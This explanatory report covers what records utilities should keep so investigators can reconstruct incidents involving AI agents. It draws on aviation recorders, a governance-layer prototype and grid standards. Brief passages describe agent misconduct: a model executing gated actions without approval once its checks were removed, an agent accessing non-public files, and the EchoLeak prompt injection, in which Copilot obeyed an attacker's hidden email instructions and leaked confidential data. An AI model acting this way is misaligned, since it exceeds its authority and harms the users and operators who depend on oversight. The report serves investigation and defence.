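# Record-keeping requirements for AI agents operating utilities and essential services

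## AI agents in utilities and the questions investigators ask

Power, water and telecom companies run their networks from control rooms and keep records of what happens there so that engineers and regulators can find the cause when supply fails. Some of these companies now use AI agents, which are software built on AI models that can carry out a task over many steps, looking up measurements, running calculations and in some cases changing equipment settings. If an agent contributes to an outage, the usual equipment records will show which breaker opened, but not what data and instructions the agent had or whether a person approved the command. Record-keeping requirements for agents specify what a utility and its suppliers must store beforehand so that investigators can recover those facts. Most of the rules that utilities follow today predate agents. A recent exception is the EU AI Act, which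 includes logging duties for high-risk systems.

### The control room and the agent

Operators monitor and control a utility's equipment from a control room. Sensors on lines, pumps and pipes measure voltage, pressure or flow. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings and displays them on the operator's screens with any alarms. The operator decides what to do and enters a command, such as opening a circuit breaker or closing a valve. SCADA sends the command to a controller at the site, which moves the equipment, and new readings show whether it worked. Engineers call this hardware and software operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office computing.

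Entering commands is a small part of a grid operator's job. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who may read a market manual, go through SCADA data, run a program that calculates power flows, check whether a line is near its thermal limit and then write a report. This mixture of text and calculation makes the job look suitable for a language model with access to tools.

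The model in an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffolding, assembles the model's input, looks in the output for a tool call, passes the call on and adds the result to the next input. A tool call is a structured request to another system, such as a query for a voltage or a command to open a valve. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or the scaffolding stops it. The model's context is everything it could read when it produced a given output, including instructions, messages, retrieved data and earlier tool results. The context is the model's only view of the network during a run, so if it holds a voltage from fifteen minutes ago, the model works from that voltage.

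An agent can have three levels of authority. It can recommend an action and leave the operator to enter any command. It can prepare a command that is sent only after a person confirms it. Or it can act alone, within limits that someone set in advance. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) offers a finer scale for AI in physical infrastructure, with four modes of oversight matched to sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences. The paper argues for keeping autonomy bounded because AI systems struggle with cascading failures that go beyond what their training assumed. In practice, an agent's level of authority often depends on the action. The same agent may read voltages freely but need a person's approval before it operates a breaker.

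### A worked design for a transmission control room

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a research prototype of an assistant for companies that run high-voltage grids. The assistant works on a digital twin, a computer model of the Greek transmission network that has 35 nodes and 46 lines and uses historical measurements. None of the assistant's tools can switch anything on the real grid.

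The operator types a question into a dashboard, and the model can respond only with a tool request or a final answer. Every tool request goes to a governance layer, which is conventional code that the model cannot bypass. The layer checks that the tool is one of nine on a whitelist and that the arguments have the right format. Six of the tools then run immediately. The other three (one simulates the loss of a line, two start forecasts) need approval, so the layer pauses and issues a token. The operator has to confirm in the dashboard, and typing "yes" into the chat is not enough. The token works once, for that user, session, tool and set of arguments, and expires after five minutes by default. After a tool runs, the layer gives the model a short summary of the result. The model can cite numbers only by reference, and the layer fills in the values. By default, the layer forces a final answer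 after five steps.

The system records each tool call, blocked request, approval and response in an audit trail, along with the arguments, status, duration, summary and raw result.

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 test tasks five times each, and the model completed 93.7% of the 590 runs. The layer's four rules (whitelisted tools only, no run over the step limit, no gated action without approval, no number from outside the layer) held in all 590 runs and in a separate set of 1,416 runs with four different models. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The checks add 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, which is too little to justify leaving them out.

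Some of the failures are more instructive for an investigator than the successes. In three runs, the task called for simulating the loss of two lines, but the model proposed only one. The approval gate worked as designed, so the approval records for those runs would be complete but would contain the wrong action. The test program approved proposals automatically in place of an operator, so the experiment does not show whether a person at the end of a night shift would have noticed the missing line. The prototype stores both the summary that the model reads and the full result, which stays in the backend. An investigator who had only the full result would overestimate how much information the model had.

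### Where agents are in use

In telecom, Deutsche Telekom runs an agent called RAN Guardian in Germany and reports that it triggered more than 100 remediation actions autonomously in its first month. (The RAN, or radio access network, is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to masts.) RAN Guardian consists of several specialised agents that, according to Deutsche Telekom, analyse the network's behaviour, detect anomalies and start corrective actions. IoT M2M Council's *Google adds agentic AI to Deutsche Telekom network* describes one event for which RAN Guardian checked 611 mobile sites in advance, found that only five reached peak load during the event, and adjusted those five. By the time the company announced a successor system in 2026, the agent had identified 237,000 events that year, and the time needed to manage a major event had fallen from hours to about a minute, according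 to TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and they measure volume and speed. An investigator would also want to know how many of the adjustments were mistakes.

The Czech Republic and Croatia are next to get RAN Guardian. Its successor, MINDR, applies the same approach across the whole network, with several agents working together to test explanations of a fault, according to Deutsche Telekom's *DT MWC2026 Factsheet MINDR* (2026). Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company wants increasingly autonomous networks but will keep human approval for critical changes. Agents in the same network will therefore take some actions alone and others only after approval. Telefónica Deutschland, which is at an earlier stage, has completed a proof of concept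 in which agents help to draw up 5G network slices, which are virtual networks for particular customers or uses, according to Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*.

Much of the published work on AI agents in the power sector is still research. Rojas and colleagues review systems that use a language model as the interface to established grid software, including one in which a planning agent proposes a fix and a second agent tests it in a sandbox. They write that the skills of agents "have barely reached" engineering work that demands verified calculation. Their prototype for diagnosing grid problems repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of limit violations by 52.3%. That is useful as an aid but far from what a control room would accept from an unsupervised operator. Even so, Lee (2026) reports in *Critical infrastructure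 is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop and that some are exploring agents at battery, solar and wind farms.

Public examples of named water utilities with agents in live operation are hard to find. SWAN, a water-industry group, plans to publish a guidebook on agents in January 2027. The open questions listed in the announcement, Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*, include where agents have succeeded and where utilities should avoid them. One supplier is still developing agents for water operators, according to the title of Water Online's *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance*.

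AI agents are documented acting live and unsupervised in mobile networks, where a bad adjustment usually means poor reception. The evidence is thinner where a bad command could flood a street or black out a city. That gap may not last. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is outrunning the ability to guard against its risks. They compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they are still struggling with. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. They argue for adding safeguards early because these become far more expensive once AI is embedded in operations. Acting early is especially important for records, because operators cannot go back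 and log what they failed to record at the time.

### New York's inventory

Regulators are still finding out how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI in their operations. *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes and quotes the order (Case 26-M-0552). Each utility had to describe each system, its purpose and the level of human oversight by 16 November. A second filing, due the same day, had to disclose the utility's policies on matters such as testing before deployment, human oversight and the ability to override the system.

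*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports the commission's concern that growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. Most of the uses mentioned in coverage of the order are modest; *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Utilities must also state whether a system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). That distinction is of limited help with agents, because a program that drafts letters to customers and one that opens breakers may both run on a generative model. The description of human oversight comes closer to what an investigator would need.

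Dennis DiBari of the regulator's staff called the inventory "step zero", but accounts differ on what utilities must do next. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said that utilities would report twice a year, and The News International presents this as a requirement, but Ampyx Cyber notes that the order's text sets only the two November filings.

An inventory helps investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't show what a system did on a given afternoon, and it goes out of date when a supplier changes the model. Ampyx Cyber adds that a utility usually has less insight into a supplier's agent than the developer has, and even developers can be slow to notice a problem. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government health statistics portal, and OpenAI says it did not become aware of this until 11 August. With the same delay, a utility that deleted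 its agent records after 30 days would have no records of the incident left to examine.

### Four kinds of record

Four terms recur in any discussion of which records to keep. The example lines below are invented and concern an electricity company's agent, which watches local voltages and may open breaker CB-14, cutting off some customers to protect the rest. Voltages are given as fractions of the normal value, and the lower limit is 0.95.

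| Record | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A list of events with their times, which a system writes as they occur | 14:07:12.481; CB-14; open command received; source agent-02 |
| Agent trace | The time-ordered record of one agent run: inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and approvals | 14:07:05; run 88, step 6; read voltage at node 7; result 0.94, measured at 13:52 |
| Reasoning trace | The text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, also called its chain of thought | "Node 7 is at 0.94, below the limit, so CB-14 should open." |
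| State snapshot | A stored copy of the condition of the agent, its tools or the plant at one moment | 14:07:00; model version 4.1, instructions version 17; CB-14 closed; node 7 at 0.99 |

From the log alone, an investigator would know that the agent cut off customers at 14:07. With the reasoning trace, the investigator would also see a seemingly sensible reason for doing so. The investigator would need both the trace and the snapshot to learn that the reading was fifteen minutes old and that the voltage had already recovered.

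### What an investigator has to establish

Many operators could not get that far today. Lee writes that too many organisations cannot establish what happened in an OT incident, when or why, because their monitoring covers office systems only or because they have invested too little in watching the plant. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, and so has an interest in the diagnosis. Adding an agent lengthens the list of things to find out. An investigator needs answers to six questions:

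1. What happened, and when? The order of events often decides the cause. If the agent's server and the substation keep time a few seconds apart, a command can appear to follow the fault that it produced.

2. What was the agent told, and what could it read? This means the context at the moment of the decision, including old values and any summary that stood in for the full data. In the example, the age of the reading is the whole case.

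3. Why did it act? A reasoning trace offers an explanation in words, and how far those words match the process that produced the action is a research question in its own right. Fluency is no guide. Rojas and colleagues point out that language models state correct and incorrect numbers with the same confidence and in the same format.

4. Who or what allowed the action? For an agent that advises, the answer is the operator who entered the command, and the investigator needs to know what recommendation was on the screen. Where approval came first, the record has to tie a person to the exact command. If the agent acted alone, somebody gave it that permission earlier, perhaps months earlier, and the investigator has to find out who did so and with what limits.

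5. Would a different input or version have changed the outcome? The direct way to find out is replay: running the episode again from stored inputs and state, unchanged or with one thing altered, such as a fresh voltage reading or last month's model. A single rerun may mislead, because a model can give different outputs from identical inputs. Mylonas and colleagues repeated every task partly for this reason, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

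6. Can the record be trusted? Entries may be missing, and a person or a program with write access may have altered them. An agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence. Mylonas and colleagues checked each run against the stored audit trail instead, and treated any run with missing or inconsistent records as a failure.

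## How accident investigators use recorders

Aviation rules determine in advance which records air accident investigators will have. An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound. Other rules cover who takes charge of the recorders after an accident and how the authorities may use them. Researchers have borrowed from this system in proposals for robots and, more recently, for AI agents.

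### What an airliner records

The first compulsory flight data recorders in the United States, in 1958, captured five parameters (time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration) on metal foil or wire, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*. The current US rule for airliners, section 121.344 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists 91 parameters, and how many apply depends mainly on the aircraft's age. An airliner built before mid-October 1991 generally needs 18 or 22, depending on its equipment. The number rises to 34 for aircraft built after that date, 57 after August 2000 and 88 after August 2002. The minimum of 88 applies only to these newer aircraft, although PlaneFYI gives it for all large aircraft. Newer Boeing 737s must also record the last three parameters on the list, which concern the yaw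 damper and a rudder valve.

*Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012), an appendix to the rule, sets a range, an accuracy and a sampling interval for each parameter. The recorder has to sample vertical acceleration eight times a second, altitude once a second and the pilots' barometric setting once every 64 seconds. All the data must agree in time to within one second. The airline also has to keep the documentation that investigators need to convert the stored values into physical units.

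The voice recorder captures whatever is audible in the cockpit rather than a set list of parameters. Its microphone, usually above and between the two pilots, picks up conversation, radio calls, stall warnings, engine noise and the click of a switch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, explains in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) that when the memory is full, new sound replaces the oldest. The first recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of sound, and the requirement later grew to two hours.

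The FAA issued a rule on 2 February 2026 that raises the minimum length of cockpit voice recordings to 25 hours for new aircraft. The American compliance dates run from May 2025 for new airliners to February 2029 for the smallest new aircraft. A separate act of Congress gives airliners already in service until 16 May 2030, according to an August 2026 FAA notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. European rules and international standards have required 25 hours since January 2021 for newly built aircraft above 27 tonnes.

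Deciding on records early saves money. In a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. In an existing aircraft, the owner has to buy a new unit for around $25,000. The FAA estimates that the equipment will cost roughly $151 million for the 30,000 or so aircraft that manufacturers will build over the next 20 years, and $582 million for the 23,000 already flying.

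Recorders also have to survive the accident. PlaneFYI describes a protected memory module that can withstand extreme impact, fire, pressure and immersion in seawater, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires a device that helps searchers find the flight data recorder under water. The latest voice recorders have a battery, so they keep recording if the aircraft's electrical system fails. The battery has the most obvious counterpart in a power company, where an agent that causes an outage could also cut power to the server that holds its log.

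### Custody and blame

If a flight ends because of an accident or another event that requires immediate notification, the airline must remove the flight data recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, often collects the voice recorder itself and has its own laboratory for retrieving the sound. If the NTSB takes no part, the FAA may investigate and take possession of the recorder, so in both cases someone other than the airline examines the recording.

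The international rules are in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, says the sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents. Courts and regulators can still assign blame, but only in separate proceedings. According to the foreword to ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the first edition dates from 1951, an amendment in 1975 gave certain investigation records privileged status, and the rule on separate proceedings was added only in 1994.

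Voice recordings have special protection because people may stop talking if they expect a recording to be used against them. An older edition of the ICAO annex bars the investigating state from releasing them for other purposes unless its judicial authorities decide that disclosure outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. Pilots and their unions opposed the 25-hour rule on similar grounds, warning that crews would censor themselves and that a longer recording would expose conversations from earlier, unrelated flights. The FAA replied that its own regulations bar it from using the recordings for civil penalties or action against a pilot's certificate. That protection has a large gap, however, because the FAA also conceded that it has no say over what an airline does with a recording once it has the device back.

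Compliance with Annex 13 is also a problem. The investigating state must publish a final report as soon as possible, and within twelve months where practicable, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. An executive at the airline association IATA told Reuters that states publish one for only about half of the accidents they investigate under the international rules (Lampert, 2026, *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*). Some states have halted investigations or handed them to other bodies. In March 2026 ICAO approved an amendment, applicable from November 2028, which adds guidance on conflicts of interest and makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. A duty to record is of limited use if nobody has to hand over the recording or if the findings are not published.

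### From a timeline to a cause

In a hypothetical case, an airliner's nose drops sharply on approach. Investigators first build a timeline by aligning the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder on a shared reference, such as the moments when a pilot pressed the radio key. The timeline shows when the nose dropped and what happened just before, but several explanations may fit it. A pilot may have pushed the control column forward, the autopilot may have commanded the descent, or a mechanical fault may have moved the elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch.

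Each of these causes would produce a different pattern in the data. The rule requires separate entries for the pilots' control inputs, the position of the control surfaces and the status of the autopilot. If the control column moved first and the autopilot was off, the pilot's input becomes the leading explanation. If the elevator moved while the column stayed still and the autopilot was off, investigators would look for a fault in the tail. A parameter is worth recording if it can help investigators distinguish between such explanations. If a recorder stored only the elevator's position, they could not rule out any of the three.

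Even the full list of 91 would not show why the pilot pushed. The voice recorder is often the only direct evidence of a pilot's reasons. Investigators lost that evidence after an incident at San Francisco in July 2017. Controllers had cleared an Air Canada Airbus A320 to land on a runway, but the crew lined up with a parallel taxiway. The aircraft descended to 100 feet and flew over two aeroplanes on the taxiway before it started to climb. By the time Air Canada's officials understood how serious the event was, the voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach.

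The NTSB still identified several serious safety issues, but according to the FAA's account, it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made decisions, how they worked together or what they perceived. With the recording, investigators could have assessed what the pilots said to each other on final approach and when, and looked for signs of fatigue or a heavy workload. They might also have learned whether one pilot had doubts and kept quiet or both were sure they were looking at the runway, two failures that call for different training.

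This incident led the NTSB to recommend 25-hour recorders in 2018. Its report listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the recorder had overwritten the relevant sound, and by January 2024 the NTSB had counted at least 14 more. Recordings of near misses are especially likely to be lost. A crash usually cuts the power, which stops the loop and preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft lands normally and the recorder keeps running, sometimes through several more flights, unless someone switches it off. An AI agent's mistake is more likely to resemble a near miss, because the software keeps working afterwards.

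### The ethical black box

In 2017 the robotics researcher Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent of the flight data recorder for robots, which they called an ethical black box. Winfield later wrote with other colleagues that the name reflects their view that it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot (one that interacts directly with people) without such a recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), which summarises the proposal, emphasises recording the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the software that vets its actions. The paper argues that these records would let an investigator find out "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. That is a reasonable hope for a program that works through explicit rules, but a language model has no such list of rules to record.

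*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later set out a draft standard for a recorder that stores sensor readings, the commands sent to motors, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions, "ideally with the reasons". Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, as in a cockpit recorder.

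The format borrows the aviation idea of fixed fields, each with a label and a set layout. One field records a motor's target position and another records the position it reached, which would let an investigator distinguish a bad command from a broken joint. Text needs more flexibility, so the draft has variable-length fields for a typed command, the robot's reply and the reason for a decision, plus one that the manufacturer can define. All of these are optional, and so is the robot's version number. Besides the basic header and checksum, the operational records have to contain only the times, so a robot could meet the draft standard and still leave an investigator with very little. For an AI agent, the version and the text would have to be compulsory, since they contain most of the evidence.

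Later work has tested the recorder as part of an investigation. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of a series of mock accidents. It was staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators. They interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then used the testimony and the black box data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. Like air accident investigators, they treated the recorder as one source among several.

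### A framework for incidents with AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) extends the approach to agents built on language models. It starts from the possible causes of an incident and works back to the records that could reveal them. Like the methods used to study human error in aviation, its three-category framework assumes a chain of causes and looks beyond the last mistake.

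System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the feedback and learning methods that shaped the model, the scaffolding, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Contextual factors belong to the particular task: an ambiguous request, a tool that was unavailable or had too many privileges, or information that was missing, outdated or planted by an attacker. Cognitive errors are the factors closest to the harm. An agent may fail to notice an input (observation), misjudge its significance (understanding), choose badly between actions (decision-making) or carry out a sound plan wrongly (action execution). These terms label flaws in observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

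The categories can overlap in a single incident. In the earlier example of breaker CB-14, the out-of-date voltage reading is a contextual factor, which the utility would address by fixing the data feed. If the scaffolding removed the time of measurement before the model received the reading, there was also a system factor, and the utility would fix the scaffolding. If the model received the time but did not account for it, the agent made an observation error, and the utility might have to change the model or take away its authority over breakers.

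Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information and mark which categories of cause each can help to identify. The table below groups them.

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and logs of scaffolding components | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts and external information given to the model | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning traces, model responses and actions, and log metadata such as timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
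| System documentation, change logs and artifacts such as scaffolding code | Yes | No | No |
| Configuration (such as version and random seed) and access to the model, mainly for reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information, including version, permissions, state and errors | No | Yes | No |

When storage is short, it would be a mistake to keep only reasoning traces and the record of the model's responses and actions, even though both cover all three columns. The table marks external information as no help with cognitive errors, yet an investigator can't tell whether a model overlooked the age of a reading without knowing whether the age was in its context. It is better to read the ticks as a guide to where a search might start than as a ranking. Ezell and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning traces can mislead, so investigators need other records to confirm any cause that a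 trace suggests.

They distinguish what goes into an incident report from what a company only retains. A report would include the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings such as the random seed, links to public documentation, and each tool's version, capabilities and required access. It would include logs only in redacted form or as extracts that reveal nothing sensitive.

The developer or deployer would keep the fuller records until an investigator asked for them. These records would include complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers, as well as training details and a log of changes for each new version. For each tool, they would also include every call the agent made or attempted, the data returned, the credentials that gave the agent access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction.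 In serious cases, investigators might also need the scaffolding code, or access to the same model version in the same runtime environment as in the incident.

This split makes sense for a utility because prompts and tool results may contain customer data or network details that an attacker could use. It depends on the company keeping the fuller set long enough. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that a company can extend when an investigation begins, and longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. By that standard, records from an agent with authority over breakers or valves should be kept longer.

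Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would then reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could identify a factor in each category from public information. Copilot's scaffolding caught neither the malicious input nor the leak in the output, the model had access to the attacker's message, and the model followed the instructions in it.

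They could not establish why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have distinguished them and followed the commands anyway. As at San Francisco, the observable events are clear, but how the decision was made is not. To go further, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the reasoning traces, and documentation of the defences before and after Microsoft's patch. Without these, outsiders also have trouble judging whether the patch removed the cause or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

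The case shows which records the framework calls for, but no investigator has used them to settle the case. Ezell and colleagues say their list is incomplete, particularly for causes specific to one industry. A water company would have to add its own causes, such as a drifting sensor or a valve that shows as closed when it is half open.

### Where the aviation model stops fitting

A regulator can list the parameters an aircraft must record because engineers know which quantities describe its flight and how fast they change. An agent's input, however, may be a voltage, a page from a manual, an operator's hurried message or, as in EchoLeak, an email from a stranger. Because nobody can say in advance which part of that input will matter, a rule that listed approved input fields would miss any new one that an attacker devised.

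The voice recorder is a better precedent for this part of the problem. It keeps every sound in the cockpit for a set period. An equivalent rule for agents would require storing the whole context for each output, without first selecting the relevant parts. Fixed fields remain useful for information that has a regular form, such as the time, the model version, the name and arguments of a tool call, and the identity of the person who approved it. For the physical plant, utilities already have devices much like flight data recorders, including disturbance recorders on power grids.

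The location of the records is a harder problem. An aircraft carries its recorders, and investigators can take them away, but an agent's records may be spread over several companies. The utility may hold the operator's messages and the breaker log, a software supplier may run the scaffolding, and the model may run on the servers of a third company, the only one that knows exactly which version answered. Ezell and colleagues point out that some AI developers offer approved customers agreements under which they store no inputs or outputs by default, and that investigators may lack access to proprietary systems. A utility could sign such an agreement for good privacy reasons and find after an outage that the developer had not stored the model's inputs and outputs.

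Aviation accidents also involve several parties, but Annex 13 gives each a defined role in the investigation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that these parties include the state with jurisdiction over the company that assembled the aircraft. A model developer has no comparable role in an investigation at a utility unless a contract or law gives it one. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure infrastructure for sharing sensitive incident data and noted that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it.

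They also warn that companies unsure of their legal liability may document less. This resembles the pilots' objection to longer voice recordings, except that a company can choose what its agents record, whereas a pilot who fears punishment can choose to say less. A promise not to use the records for blame would therefore have to come with a duty to make them.

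## What power, water and telecom operators already record

Utilities were recording how their equipment behaved long before anyone connected an AI agent to it. In North America, power companies follow detailed recording rules that were developed because a blackout in 2003 was hard to investigate. Water companies hold years of laboratory results but may have much poorer records of who changed a setting. Telecom companies log changes to their networks because one error can cut off millions of customers.

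### Recorders on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards that high-voltage grid companies in the United States and much of Canada must follow. One of these, PRC-002, requires three kinds of recording. The current version, PRC-002-5, appears in *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (Coordonnateur de la fiabilité, 2026), a filing by Québec's reliability coordinator.

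A sequence-of-events recorder records when each circuit breaker opens or closes. Engineers combine these times from many substations to work out the order in which lines went out of service.

A fault recorder captures the waveforms of voltage and current during a disturbance such as a short circuit. It saves a record when it detects a trigger, such as low voltage or unusually high current. It must take at least 16 samples per cycle of the alternating current, or 960 a second on a 60-hertz grid. The record usually has to cover at least 30 cycles, or half a second, including two from before the trigger.

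Waveforms can help identify the physical cause of a fault. When a line in Ohio failed in 2003, data from its protective relays (devices that detect faults and open breakers) showed the typical pattern of a tree touching a line, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. Investigators used the same data to locate the fault, and a field team found the remains of a tree there.

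A dynamic disturbance recorder records slower swings in voltage, current, power and frequency, which can spread across a region over seconds or minutes. PRC-002-5 requires it to sample at least 960 times a second, store values at least 30 times a second and run continuously. Older equipment that can save only triggered records is exempt from continuous recording, but each record must last at least three minutes.

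Solar farms, wind farms and batteries have a separate standard, PRC-028. Most of them connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can disconnect in a fraction of a second, depending on their settings. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024) cites reports that called for recorders at solar and wind plants after several disturbances, including those named after the Blue Cut and Canyon 2 fires. The standard took effect on 1 April 2025, but NERC is phasing in compliance, as Ianni explains in *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals*.

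The table compares PRC-002-5 with the text of PRC-028-1, NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*.

| Requirement | PRC-002-5 | PRC-028-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock accuracy, against Coordinated Universal Time | Within 2 milliseconds | Within 1 millisecond; within 100 for individual inverters and turbines |
| Fault recording rate | 16 samples per cycle | 64 samples per cycle |
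| Usual length of a fault record | At least half a second | At least 2 seconds |
| Dynamic disturbance recording | Sampled 960 times and stored 30 times a second | Sampled 960 times and stored 60 times a second |
| Data must stay retrievable for | 10 calendar days | 20 calendar days |
| Owner must supply data within | 30 days of a request | 15 days of a request |

Two clocks that are each within 2 milliseconds of the correct time can disagree by up to 4 milliseconds, so investigators can't be sure of the order of events less than 4 milliseconds apart. The clocks of two individual inverters can disagree by up to 200 milliseconds. An AI agent typically takes seconds to produce a command, so either level of accuracy would be enough to place the command before or after a breaker opened. But the standards apply to the recorders, and they don't require the agent's server to keep the same time.

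The recorders also leave much of the network uncovered. Under PRC-002-5, each transmission company uses a set method to choose the points that need sequence-of-events and fault recording, and repeats the selection at least every five years. The standard applies to the bulk electric system, roughly everything at 100 kilovolts and above. It would not cover a breaker that supplies a few streets, as CB-14 in the earlier example might.

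The recordings also have to stay retrievable for only 10 days. The standard's three-year retention period applies only to evidence of compliance, which can be as little as a station drawing. Ten days is workable after a blackout, which people notice immediately, but too short for a mistake that goes unnoticed for weeks, as the OpenAI agent's did on the Australian portal.

### Records from the control room

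After the 2003 blackout, NERC asked the companies involved for recorder data, SCADA logs, alarm logs, operators' logs, transcripts and other records. Investigators collected more than 10,000 files.

The SCADA archive stores readings, alarms and commands. Its readings are much further apart than a fault recorder's. In 2003, grid companies exchanged real-time data every two to four seconds, and a fault can start and finish between two such readings. The archive may still be the most useful plant record for investigating an agent, because an agent that works through SCADA receives these readings but not the fault recorder's waveforms.

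NERC's recorder standards do not cover this archive. In *Disturbance Monitoring Requirements in IEEE 2800-2022 and NERC Reliability Std PRC-028*, Patel (2024) compares PRC-028 with IEEE 2800, a technical standard for inverter-based plants, and notes that only IEEE 2800 includes SCADA data. Many archives save space by storing a new value only when a reading has changed by more than a set amount, so the stored value can differ slightly from the one an operator or agent received.

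Operators keep written shift logs, and control rooms commonly record phone calls. NERC's communications standard, COM-002, requires a person who receives a spoken operating instruction to repeat it back, so a recording captures both the instruction and how the recipient understood it. When an agent sends a command through software, there is no spoken exchange to record.

Security logs are the fourth source. NERC's standard CIP-007 requires grid companies to log successful and failed logins and detected malicious code on important control systems. For the most critical systems, companies must keep these logs for at least 90 days where technically feasible. Login records show which account had access and when. They were designed to catch intruders, and an agent using its own valid account would look normal.

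### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. The task force that investigated the blackout counted more than 800 events, such as lines disconnecting and generators shutting down. Most happened between 16:06 and 16:12, and investigators had trouble putting them in order.

Much of the data had time stamps, but the clocks did not all follow the national standard. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems attributed this to backlogs on some recording computers and to clocks that companies had not calibrated. A backlogged computer may stamp an event with the time it processed the event rather than when it occurred. An overloaded server could cause the same error in an agent's log.

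The task force compared establishing the sequence to assembling a very large puzzle. It recommended GPS-synchronised recorders at every category of facility whose data investigators might need. NERC presented PRC-002-2, an earlier version of its standard, as a way to carry out that recommendation. That version took effect in the United States in July 2016, twelve years after the task force's final report.

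Some records were missing because the software that produced them had failed. At FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble began, one program both raised alarms and kept the alarm log. It stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. The main server failed at 14:41. The backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, and the alarms were still frozen.

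For more than an hour, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room realised that the computer system had failed. A 345-kilovolt line tripped and reconnected at 14:27. When the neighbouring company AEP called about it, FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry, and its operator dismissed the report. Some paper charts on the wall kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading.

An empty log can mean that nothing happened or that logging stopped. The task force pointed out that an alarm system can be set up to warn of its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's had no such function. An agent's log needs the same protection, for example a regular entry confirming that the logger is running. The fault could also corrupt existing alarm logs, and the supplier's patch came with a tool to repair them (The Register, 2004).

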